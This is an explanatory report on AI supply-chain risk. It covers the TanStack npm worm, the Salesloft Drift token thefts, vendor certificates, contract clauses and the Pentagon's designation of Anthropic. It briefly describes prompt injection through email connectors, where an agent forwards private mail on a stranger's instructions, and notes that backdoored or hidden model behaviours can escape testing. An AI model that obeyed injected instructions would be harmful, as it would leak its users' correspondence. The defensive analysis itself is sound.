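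Their claim usually holds in practice, but it doesn't have to. Developers can make smaller training runs repeatable on identical equipment by forcing much of the arithmetic into a fixed order, though this slows training somewhat. Even then, few customers could afford to repeat the training of a large model.

Cesarano and Monperrus would use attestations only for the training itself, since outsiders can still check the data preparation and packaging by comparing hashes. An auditor could also check whether a repeated run gives statistically similar results, though that might miss a backdoor. Secure hardware could attest to the training run, but not yet at the scale of the largest models.

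Versioning lets an operator record and restore a working combination of parts. A search index works only with the model that turned its documents into numbers, and an adapter (a small add-on that fine-tuning produces) works only with the exact model it was trained on. No standard file declares these links, so an operator can update one part and break another without seeing an error. Cesarano and Monperrus want a lock file for the whole AI system, but it could not pin a rented model without the provider's cooperation.

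Observability means operators can notice a change in behaviour and trace it to a cause. If the utility rebuilds its document index, tightens a filter and edits its instructions to the model in the same fortnight, and the answers then get worse, it will struggle to tell which change caused the decline.

Traceability means following a part back to its sources and forward to everything made from it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset behind Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to those models. A model may also have several parents, as when developers average the weights of two others. Existing attestation formats can't represent multiple parents, and current AI-BOMs describe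 each part without linking the parts across companies.

### How TanStack's pipeline gave up its token

TanStack's software is ordinary code, so it raises none of these problems. Its free JavaScript libraries are used to build websites, and developers install them from npm, the JavaScript equivalent of PyPI. TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how an attacker combined three weaknesses, none of which would have been enough alone.

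On May 10, 2026, the attacker copied one of TanStack's projects on GitHub and renamed the copy so that a search for copies would miss it. The next morning, the attacker used the copy to propose a change to the original project. TanStack had a workflow that ran the code in each proposal to measure how it would affect the size of the software. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before running a stranger's code, but this workflow used a setting that skips the approval and runs the workflow inside the project's trusted environment.

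The code then saved an altered version of the project's cache under the label that the release workflow would later look up. The cache is a store of downloaded packages that workflows share to save time. The workflow's author had tried to limit what such a job could do, but the limits didn't apply to the cache. Two minutes later, the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, leaving the altered cache in place.

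Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered cache, which put the attacker's code on the machine. The code searched the machine's memory, took the publishing token and uploaded malicious packages directly to npm. The workflow skipped its own publishing step because its tests failed, but this did not stop the uploads. Another merge set off a second batch. In six minutes the attacker published 84 versions of 42 packages.

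TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first upload. It couldn't remove most of the packages, because npm doesn't let a publisher withdraw software that other packages depend on. Users could therefore keep installing them for hours more, until npm's staff intervened.

The TanStack attack cleverly combined techniques that were already public. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) quotes TanStack as calling the approach "sophisticated", but a researcher had documented the cache weakness in 2024. The script that searched the memory was an exact copy of one from a March 2025 attack, including a comment crediting its source.

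### Mistral AI, OpenAI and other victims

The malware collected credentials for cloud services, code repositories and package stores. If a victim maintained other packages, the malware published infected versions of those too. It also added itself to Claude Code and Visual Studio Code, two programming tools, so that it ran again whenever a developer opened them. Security companies call the worm Mini Shai-Hulud. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) links it to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM.

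Journal du Net's *Supply chain attack* counts 168 affected packages on npm and two on PyPI. They included 65 from the automation company UiPath and others from the search project OpenSearch and Guardrails AI, which makes filters for models' answers.

Through the TanStack packages, the worm also infected the device of a developer at Mistral AI, the French model company, and used it to publish malicious versions of the libraries that customers' programs use to reach Mistral's models. These versions were available for just over three hours on the night of May 12. The malware could not run in the npm versions because they lacked a file it needed, but the Python version, mistralai 2.4.6, worked as the attackers intended. TeamPCP later threatened to leak about five gigabytes of Mistral's internal source code and asked $25,000 for it.

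Some variants checked whether a stolen GitHub token had been revoked and could then delete the user's files. Victims therefore needed to disconnect and clean the machine before revoking its tokens, although the usual priority with a stolen credential is to revoke it quickly.

The worm reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the worm stole a limited amount of credential material from code repositories the two employees could open, and that the company found no evidence of access to customer data or changes to its software. The repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced the certificates as a precaution. It had already done this for its Mac apps in April, after a North Korean group compromised Axios, another JavaScript library, and the malicious version reached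 the workflow that signed those apps.

Replacing a certificate takes time because genuine apps depend on the old one. If OpenAI had revoked it immediately, Apple's security system might have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine copies of ChatGPT. OpenAI instead arranged for Apple's system to stop approving new apps signed with the old certificate, and gave Mac users until June 12 to update.

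The stolen credentials caused damage elsewhere for months. In September, The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported that someone had used a token linked to the attack to copy about 170 private repositories from the account of a former employee of CrowdSec, a security company.

### What the valid attestations proved

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid attestations. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project that maintains the SLSA standard, explains that the attacker used the stolen token to obtain signatures from Sigstore in the normal way. The attestations correctly named GitHub's build service, TanStack's repository and its release workflow. A customer could not have distinguished them from the attestations on TanStack's genuine packages, even by checking that each one named the expected workflow.

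Early reports overstated the level of assurance. The Hacker News quoted a researcher at the security company StepSecurity who described the attestations as Build Level 3. According to SLSA, npm's attestations reach only Level 2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but it also defines the levels, and a shared cache breaks the Level 3 rules.

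This evidence concerns TanStack's own packages. Mistral's malicious releases came through a developer's device, and packages uploaded from a device normally have no build attestation. If Mistral's genuine releases carried attestations, customers who required them might have rejected the malicious versions.

Provenance identifies the pipeline that made a file, but can't show whether the pipeline was under its owner's control at the time. Other attacks besides TanStack have shown this limit. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. In the second of the year's two LiteLLM attacks, in October, the company's own pipeline signed the malicious release.

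SLSA argues that a Level 3 builder would have prevented the TanStack attack, which is true almost by definition because Level 3 forbids one build from planting files in another's cache. But on GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by handing the build to a shared workflow, so their customers have to trust whoever controls that workflow. Level 3 also doesn't stop a project from running strangers' code with too much access, which was TanStack's first error, or from building malicious source code that a maintainer has approved.

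### The case for keeping them

Attestations still expose releases made outside the pipeline. The stranger who uploaded a fake PyTorch component in 2022 could not have produced an attestation from PyTorch's repository, so an installer that required one would have rejected the package. In the first LiteLLM attack, in March 2026, the attackers apparently bypassed the pipeline, and the same check could have stopped them if LiteLLM's releases had normally carried attestations. However, many harmless packages have no attestation, so a customer who requires one must either refuse those packages or make exceptions.

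Attestations can also help with detection. Each one can be traced to a specific workflow run, and both runs that released TanStack's malicious packages failed. A successful release shouldn't come from a failed run, so SLSA suggests that an alert for this mismatch would have caught the attack within minutes. But standard verification tools don't check for this mismatch, and TanStack points out that a more careful attacker would have avoided breaking the tests.

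Independent rebuilding protects ordinary software better. A separate organisation builds each package from source on its own machines, and customers install that copy. TanStack's altered cache would not have reached that copy. Rebuilding doesn't work for model training, for the reason Cesarano and Monperrus give.

France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, expects bills of materials to shorten the response to a breach (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026), and an organisation with up-to-date bills could have searched them for TanStack's 84 versions. But the worm ran as soon as somebody installed a package, whether or not the package ended up in a product. A bill for ChatGPT would not have led OpenAI to the two infected devices. An organisation also needs a record of what its developers install on their own machines, which the G7's fields don't cover.

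After the Axios attack, OpenAI began introducing a minimum age for new packages, along with software that checks their provenance. The two devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The minimum age would have blocked the malicious packages because they were new, whereas a check that looked only for valid provenance would have accepted them.

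## Vetting AI vendors and the Salesloft Drift breach

A minimum age for packages protects an organisation from software it installs, but not from a vendor that runs software elsewhere and holds a standing key to the organisation's records. In August 2025, an intruder used such keys to copy customer records from many companies. All the keys came from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Drift's owner, Salesloft, makes software for sales teams.

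Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Fewer had data stolen. Okta, for example, is counted among the 700 in CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, but it kept the intruder out. When CyberScoop wrote about the attack, nearly 40 companies had publicly said it involved them, and more than 20 of them sell cyber security products.

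### How the tokens opened customer records

Drift could send information from chats to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of customers and support requests. An administrator approved the connection, and Salesforce then issued Drift an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets one program use an account on another service without the password. Unless the customer has set further conditions, the service accepts the token from anyone who presents it.

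Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response company, and published Mandiant's findings in the Clari/Salesloft *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. The published findings don't cover how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

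*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what followed. From August 8 to August 18, the intruder exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for cloud keys, passwords and other credentials. Google judged that the main aim was to collect credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20.

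Cloudflare (2025), a network company that used Drift on its website, published the most detailed timeline of any victim. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12. Over the next few days they counted records, studied how staff handled support cases and looked up the limits on how much data a program could request. On August 17 they copied the text of the support cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds, then deleted the job that copied it. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any.

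### Why some customers escaped

The cloud security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. It had left the token active, planning to retire it by the end of August once it was sure that nothing still depended on it, but the intruder used the token first. *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident* (Curry, 2025) lists the stolen data, which included customers' names, phone numbers, licence details and text from some support cases. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes a similar loss, mostly of business contacts and basic case data.

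Okta, which makes login software, still used Drift, and the intruder tried to use a valid token to reach its Salesforce account. The account accepted Drift requests only from Drift's known internet addresses, and the intruder's requests came from elsewhere. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this restriction the most important control that prevented a breach. Sophos (2025), another security company, used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce. Its subsidiary Secureworks had removed Drift and all its connections in April.

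These accounts come from the companies themselves, and Okta sells products that enforce some of the controls it recommends. But other evidence supports Okta's explanation. The IP addresses Google listed for the intruder belong to rented cloud machines and exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Salesloft told customers to treat any connection from outside Drift's published IP addresses as suspect.

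With more care, the intruder might have bypassed the IP address restriction. The intruder had been inside Drift's cloud environment, and requests sent from there might have carried an approved address. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, suspects that a single script tried all the tokens in quick succession and gave up where it failed. Cloudflare's records suggest that the intruder was more patient, at least with a victim whose systems were accessible.

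### Which questions could have mattered

Sam Curry, Zscaler's security chief, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds or thousands of others. A vendor can honestly answer that it restricts access to its source code even if those restrictions are about to fail. Asking whether Salesloft had suffered a breach would probably not have helped either, because the company did not announce that it had detected a problem until August, five months after the intrusion began.

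A more technical question might have revealed the weakness. Mandiant's clean-up included eliminating personal access tokens for GitHub and replacing passwords found in the code. A customer could have asked beforehand whether staff used such tokens and whether the code contained passwords. But the customer would have had to think to ask, and the person filling in the form would have had to know the answer.

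The questions most likely to help were about the connection to Drift, because customers could act on the answers through settings they controlled, which they could not do with answers about the vendor's internal practices. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that Salesloft published Drift's IP address ranges before the attack, and Salesforce lets customers restrict a connection to specified addresses. A customer that asked where Drift's requests would come from could therefore have blocked requests from anywhere else. Customers could also have asked which records Drift needed and who would cancel its token when they stopped using it.

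The Drift breach shows that passing a vendor questionnaire is weak evidence of safety, since so many customers had approved the same vendor. One breach can't prove that questionnaires are useless, because they may have screened out worse vendors.

### Ranking vendors and asking for evidence

Suppose the water utility is considering a chat agent like Drift. The purchase is small and the marketing department wants it, so it could easily escape scrutiny. The utility should rank the vendor by what the tool can reach. If the tool connects to customer records, the vendor belongs near the top, with the model provider and the cloud host. Curry draws the same lesson from Zscaler's experience, saying there are "no small vendors in an API-connected world" (an API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another).

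The ranking requires a list, which many organisations lack. In a survey by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of the 18 respondents reported limited or partial visibility. All 18 were taking part in a workshop on AI supply chains, so they may have been more aware of the gaps than most.

For a high-ranking vendor, the utility should ask for evidence it can test. Since late 2023, Okta has expected its critical online suppliers to support five controls:

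- central login, so that staff don't keep separate passwords for each service
- automatic creation and removal of accounts
- address restrictions for people who log in
- address and program restrictions for software that connects
- detailed activity logs and alerts

The utility can ask the vendor to demonstrate each of these in a trial account, because a tick on a form doesn't show whether the utility can switch the feature on or what it breaks. Bradbury concedes that setting address restrictions can take days or weeks of testing, so a small utility might do it only for the vendors that hold the most sensitive data.

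In October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another service that connects to Salesforce, and gained access to the tokens of more than 200 organisations. Okta, also a Gainsight customer, reports that the same restrictions protected it again.

### What certificates attest

Many buyers ask for a certificate instead of testing a vendor's controls themselves. A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion on a vendor's controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The vendor writes the description of the audited system, so the buyer needs to check that it includes the service they are buying.

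ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies that a company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results. The certificate covers a stated part of the business and gives little information about how well any one control works.

Both schemes deal with suppliers to some extent. *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack*, published by Bastion, which sells compliance services, cites SOC 2 criteria on risks from outside software and on approving and testing changes, including dependency updates. A thorough auditor could have asked why LiteLLM's release pipeline ran a security scanner without pinning its version, the weakness behind the March 2026 attack. But the criteria state aims and let each company choose its controls, so two companies with SOC 2 reports can have very different defences.

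### Who stood behind LiteLLM's certificates

LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve, a start-up that used AI to speed up compliance work, according to DigitalToday, citing TechCrunch. By then, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver had accused Delve of generating fake compliance reports and relying on supposedly American auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

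An investigation based on a leaked internal spreadsheet alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Similar wording alone would be weak evidence, since auditors commonly reuse standard text. A more serious allegation is that draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence.

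Delve denied the accusations. According to TechInformed, the company said that it conducts no audits, that independent licensed auditors issue every final report, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. If so, another firm signed LiteLLM's report, while Delve prepared the evidence and perhaps introduced the auditor. On March 24, the day of the first LiteLLM attack, Delve offered its customers free repeat audits.

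Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, asked it to leave because trust had broken down. That was an investor's decision, not a finding of fraud, and Analytics Drift reported that no regulator or professional body had taken formal action by April 4. LiteLLM's use of Delve is well supported, but the claim that its certificates were fake is still an allegation.

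LiteLLM decided within a week of the attack to seek new SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification with Vanta, a competitor of Delve. Dholakia announced the decision in *LiteLLM + Vanta* and presented it as part of a commitment to security and transparency. LiteLLM's technology chief added that the company would pick its own independent auditor. The accusations against Delve and the malware had emerged within days of each other, and either would have given customers a reason to doubt the old certificates. There is no evidence that a false certificate caused the attack, which came through a compromised scanner.

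LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* reports that the company completed its SOC 2 audit in September with an independent auditor's approval, but does not mention ISO 27001. The master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May was still valid then, and an attacker used it in October to take over the company's releases. The auditor could have missed the key without being careless, because it belonged to an experimental system that may have been outside the audit, and auditors usually test samples of a company's work.

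This is stronger evidence than the Delve affair that certificates have limits, because it doesn't depend on anyone having cheated. An audit covers a chosen system over a past period. In the week of the October attack, LiteLLM also relaxed its rule for approving releases, which a report issued in September could not have covered.

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests questions that would help a buyer see these gaps: what the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, how independent the auditor was and what monitoring continues between reports. It also recommends scrutiny when the reports of dozens or hundreds of organisations all record no incidents. For LiteLLM, it would have been useful to ask whether the audit included every system holding a credential that could affect a release.

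The accounting profession has begun to respond to pressure on the quality of SOC 2 audits. In May 2026, the AICPA gave guidance to the accountants who review other firms' audits, as firms take on more SOC 2 work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Better review should catch more poor audits, but a SOC 2 report still covers a past period and doesn't guarantee that a vendor is secure now.

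A buyer worried about stolen tokens may learn more from a narrow, recent assessment than from a general certificate. For example, after the token thefts, Clari, a sales software company that later merged with Salesloft, hired the security company GuidePoint to examine how its systems check identities and permissions.

### Narrowing access

The utility decides what the vendor's token can access, whatever the vendor's answers. A chat agent that collects sales enquiries needs to create new records but probably doesn't need to export the text of every support case. Cloudflare now advises giving each outside application only the access it needs, never connecting it through an administrator's account, and restricting the IP addresses it can connect from.

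For a billing assistant, the utility could go further and build a small service that returns one customer's balance after that customer has logged in. The vendor's token would work only with this service. A thief could still misuse the token, but couldn't download the whole customer database with one request. The service takes some programming time to build, and the utility has to maintain it.

Replacing tokens often is less effective than it seems. Cloudflare began changing the secrets for its outside services every week. In its own breach, about four and a half days passed between the intruder's first login and the export, so a weekly change on a random day would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between them. Even then, an intruder who was still inside the vendor's systems could have stolen the replacement.

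Binding a token to one program is stronger. Under a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, the program proves with each request that it holds a secret key tied to the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Bradbury thinks this would have prevented the Drift thefts, which is plausible if the intruder couldn't have reached the keys. The method works only if both the vendor and the service it connects to support it, so the utility should ask about it before buying.

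### Contract clauses for AI

The eight agencies' advice on contracts is useful only if the wording covers how AI services work. The utility might begin with the following clauses, which are examples for a lawyer to adapt.

| Subject | Possible wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The supplier and its subcontractors will not train or adjust any model on our prompts, files, answers or feedback. | Prevents a use that is very hard to reverse once a model has learned from the data |
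| Model changes | The supplier will give 30 days' notice of a new model version and keep the old one available during that time, except for urgent security fixes. | Gives the utility time to repeat its tests |
| Fourth parties | The supplier will name every company that handles our data and give 30 days' notice of additions. We may object or leave without penalty. | Lets the utility check a new company before its data goes there |
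| Incidents | The supplier will tell us within 24 hours of suspecting unauthorised access to our data or credentials, including at a subcontractor. | Starts the clock at suspicion instead of confirmation |
| Audit | The supplier will provide full audit reports and logs of access to our data, and will answer written questions after an incident. | Gives a small customer evidence without a site visit |

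The training clause has to name prompts, answers and feedback because a supplier might otherwise argue that "customer data" means only uploaded files. Notice of a model change has to identify the exact version, since the supplier can alter a model while keeping its public name. Thirty days' notice is enough only if the utility already has a set of test questions to run.

Salesloft's notices show how a vendor can disclose fourth parties. In the first half of 2026, it announced three new companies that would process data for Drift and other Salesloft services, and gave a date for each. Such a notice helps most if customers receive it before their data is shared and have a right to refuse.

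A Cloudflare customer that pasted a password into a support ticket probably had no contract with Salesloft. Salesloft was that customer's fourth party, as Mixpanel was for OpenAI's customers. Sophos asked its data processors that had connections to Drift whether the breach had affected them. By September 3, two had confirmed that they were unaffected, and a third had not yet answered.

The Drift breach also shows how a deadline for reporting incidents can help. Salesloft cut the Salesforce connections on August 20, but it and Salesforce did not tell Cloudflare of the abuse until August 23. With a 24-hour deadline, Cloudflare would have known two days earlier. The intruder had already copied the support cases on August 17, but earlier notice would have left less time to exploit the passwords in them.

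Notice took longer to reach companies further along the chain. Cloudflare told affected customers on September 2, 16 days after the theft. It had already replaced its own tokens as it found them, but only the customers could change the passwords for other companies' services that they had pasted into tickets. The utility should therefore ask for early notice, even if the supplier doesn't yet know which records the thief took.

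Early notices can also be wrong. Salesloft first said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28, Google's investigators advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. A contract should require the vendor to send updates as the investigation proceeds. The utility should cancel all of the vendor's tokens after the first warning if it can operate without them.

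An audit clause is of limited use to a small customer. A large AI company is unlikely to let a water utility inspect its data centres, and the utility may lack the staff to do it. The utility would do better to negotiate for access logs, which would let it investigate its own account without waiting for the supplier.

### Watching the connection and leaving the vendor

The Drift intruder left signs a customer could have detected. Some of the intruder's software identified itself to Salesforce as a "Multi-Org-Fetcher". At Cloudflare, the August 12 login came from a cloud address that Drift did not normally use. An alert for any new address would have given the company more than four days to cancel the token before the export.

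Such an alert is hard to set up because the traffic passes between two outside services and never crosses the customer's own network. Cloudflare acknowledges that logs of this traffic can be difficult to capture. Before signing, the utility should check that the service holding its records will supply the logs and that someone will read the alerts.

Ending a subscription may not cancel the vendor's access, so leaving a vendor safely requires cancelling that access too. Zscaler delayed doing this to avoid breaking anything that still used the token. Suspending the connection for a few days would have shown whether anything depended on it, because those systems would have failed visibly and staff could have restored the connection. Secureworks had removed its Drift connections four months before the thefts, so the intruder had none to use.

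The utility also needs a plan for suddenly losing a vendor's service. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and restored it on September 16, with some connections to other services still missing. In the meantime, the chat window disappeared from customers' websites. Salesforce also cut off Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although Mandiant found no evidence of more than limited reconnaissance there. Some customers had to move records by spreadsheet. A telephone number and an enquiry form might adequately replace the utility's chat window if staff know how to put them on the website quickly.

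In a survey by Plexal and Oxford, five of the 18 respondents (28%) said their organisation had changed vendors because of concerns about trust or compliance. Some of the five may have worked for the same organisation and described the same change.

### Connectors that reach email and files

An AI agent that answers emails or finds documents needs a connector, which is software that links it to the mailbox or file store. The connector may come from the AI company, the email provider or an unknown developer who published it online. It usually holds an OAuth token like Drift's, so its maker becomes a vendor with access to everything the token covers.

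Attackers have already abused a connector of this kind. Drift's email feature linked its chat agent to customers' Google Workspace mailboxes. On August 9, 2025, the intruder used stolen tokens to read email in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of accounts. The intruder could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same organisation. Google later cancelled the tokens and switched off the connection.

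The intruder did not need to manipulate the AI, because they could use the token to access the mailbox directly. Testing how the chat agent responded to hostile messages would not have revealed this danger. Connectors also create a risk that Drift's stolen tokens did not involve. If an agent can read and send email, a stranger may be able to email it instructions, and the model might follow them by forwarding private correspondence.

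Ordinary vetting can miss connectors because an employee can link a free tool to their work email by clicking "allow", without involving the purchasing department. Plexal and Oxford's workshop participants reported that such unofficial use of AI was increasingly common. The utility can set its email service so that only an administrator can approve new connectors, and review existing approvals to find tools that nobody uses.

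For each connector it approves, the utility should record who makes it, where the maker stores the token, and which mailboxes or folders the connector can open. A connector that drafts replies can often work without permission to send them. The utility can limit one that searches engineering manuals to its own folder in the file store. If someone then steals that connector's token from the maker, they can read the manuals but not the utility's correspondence.

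## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and bans on suppliers

In March 2026, the US Defense Department designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although it had earlier cleared the company for classified work after 18 months of vetting. The two sides disagreed about what the military could use Anthropic's language model, Claude, for. Nobody had broken into the company or tampered with the model.

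### Two limits on use

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks a target by itself.

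Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. On February 24, 2026, he gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

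Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notices of the designation on March 4. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes it as the first such designation of an American company.

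### The two laws

Hegseth used two laws that sound alike but differ in whom they cover.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| What it allows | Excluding a supplier from national security systems | Barring the agency's contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it |
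| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Court set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | Court upheld the designation on September 25, 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for ordering contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

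### What each side argued

The Pentagon relied mainly on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

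The government also pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic planning sabotage, because a commander who isn't sure whether a system will carry out an order has a problem even if the supplier is honest about its limits.

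Anthropic replied that it had no control over Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The company said it could not see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A new version had to replace the old one completely, after cloud providers and the Pentagon had tested it. Anthropic's lawyer added that the government could choose not to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

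The government offered no evidence against this technical account and shifted to arguing that Anthropic might poison future versions. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand, and that § 3252 covers covert sabotage rather than open disagreement about a contract.

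Lin relied heavily on the government's conduct. Michael finished his memo after Hegseth had already announced the result. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with cybersecurity uses. Nothing in the record showed that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, and the required risk assessment came from the wrong office. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

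Under the 2018 law, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this counts as manipulating the product. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

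The majority also allowed Hegseth to break completely with Anthropic instead of examining how every contractor used Claude. It treated the lack of advance notice as harmless because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth and failed to change his mind.

The two courts' readings of the laws are compatible, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy.

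The courts may have differed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went much further than a dispute over military use required. The appeals court considered only the exclusion from Pentagon work, which such a dispute could more easily explain.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and therefore requires deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

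Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for such a prediction. The exclusion stays in force in the meantime.

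The Pentagon's designation does not cover the rest of the government. In December, Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's US government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

### Would the argument cover any hosted model?

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the majority that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates. The majority didn't need to find that the company could access the Pentagon's computers. The Pentagon could keep using a version it had already tested, but the court thought the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Each new version gives the maker another chance to change what the model will do.

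This is correct as a description of a technical risk, and the risk applies to every model a customer didn't train. Testing each version before use reduces the risk but can't remove it, because no test reliably finds every hidden behaviour.

The argument applies even more strongly to a hosted model, such as one the water utility rents, because the provider can change it without notice or cut off access. Anthropic could do neither to a copy of Claude Gov that the Pentagon had already installed. If training alone is enough to meet the technical part of the test, every hosted model meets it.

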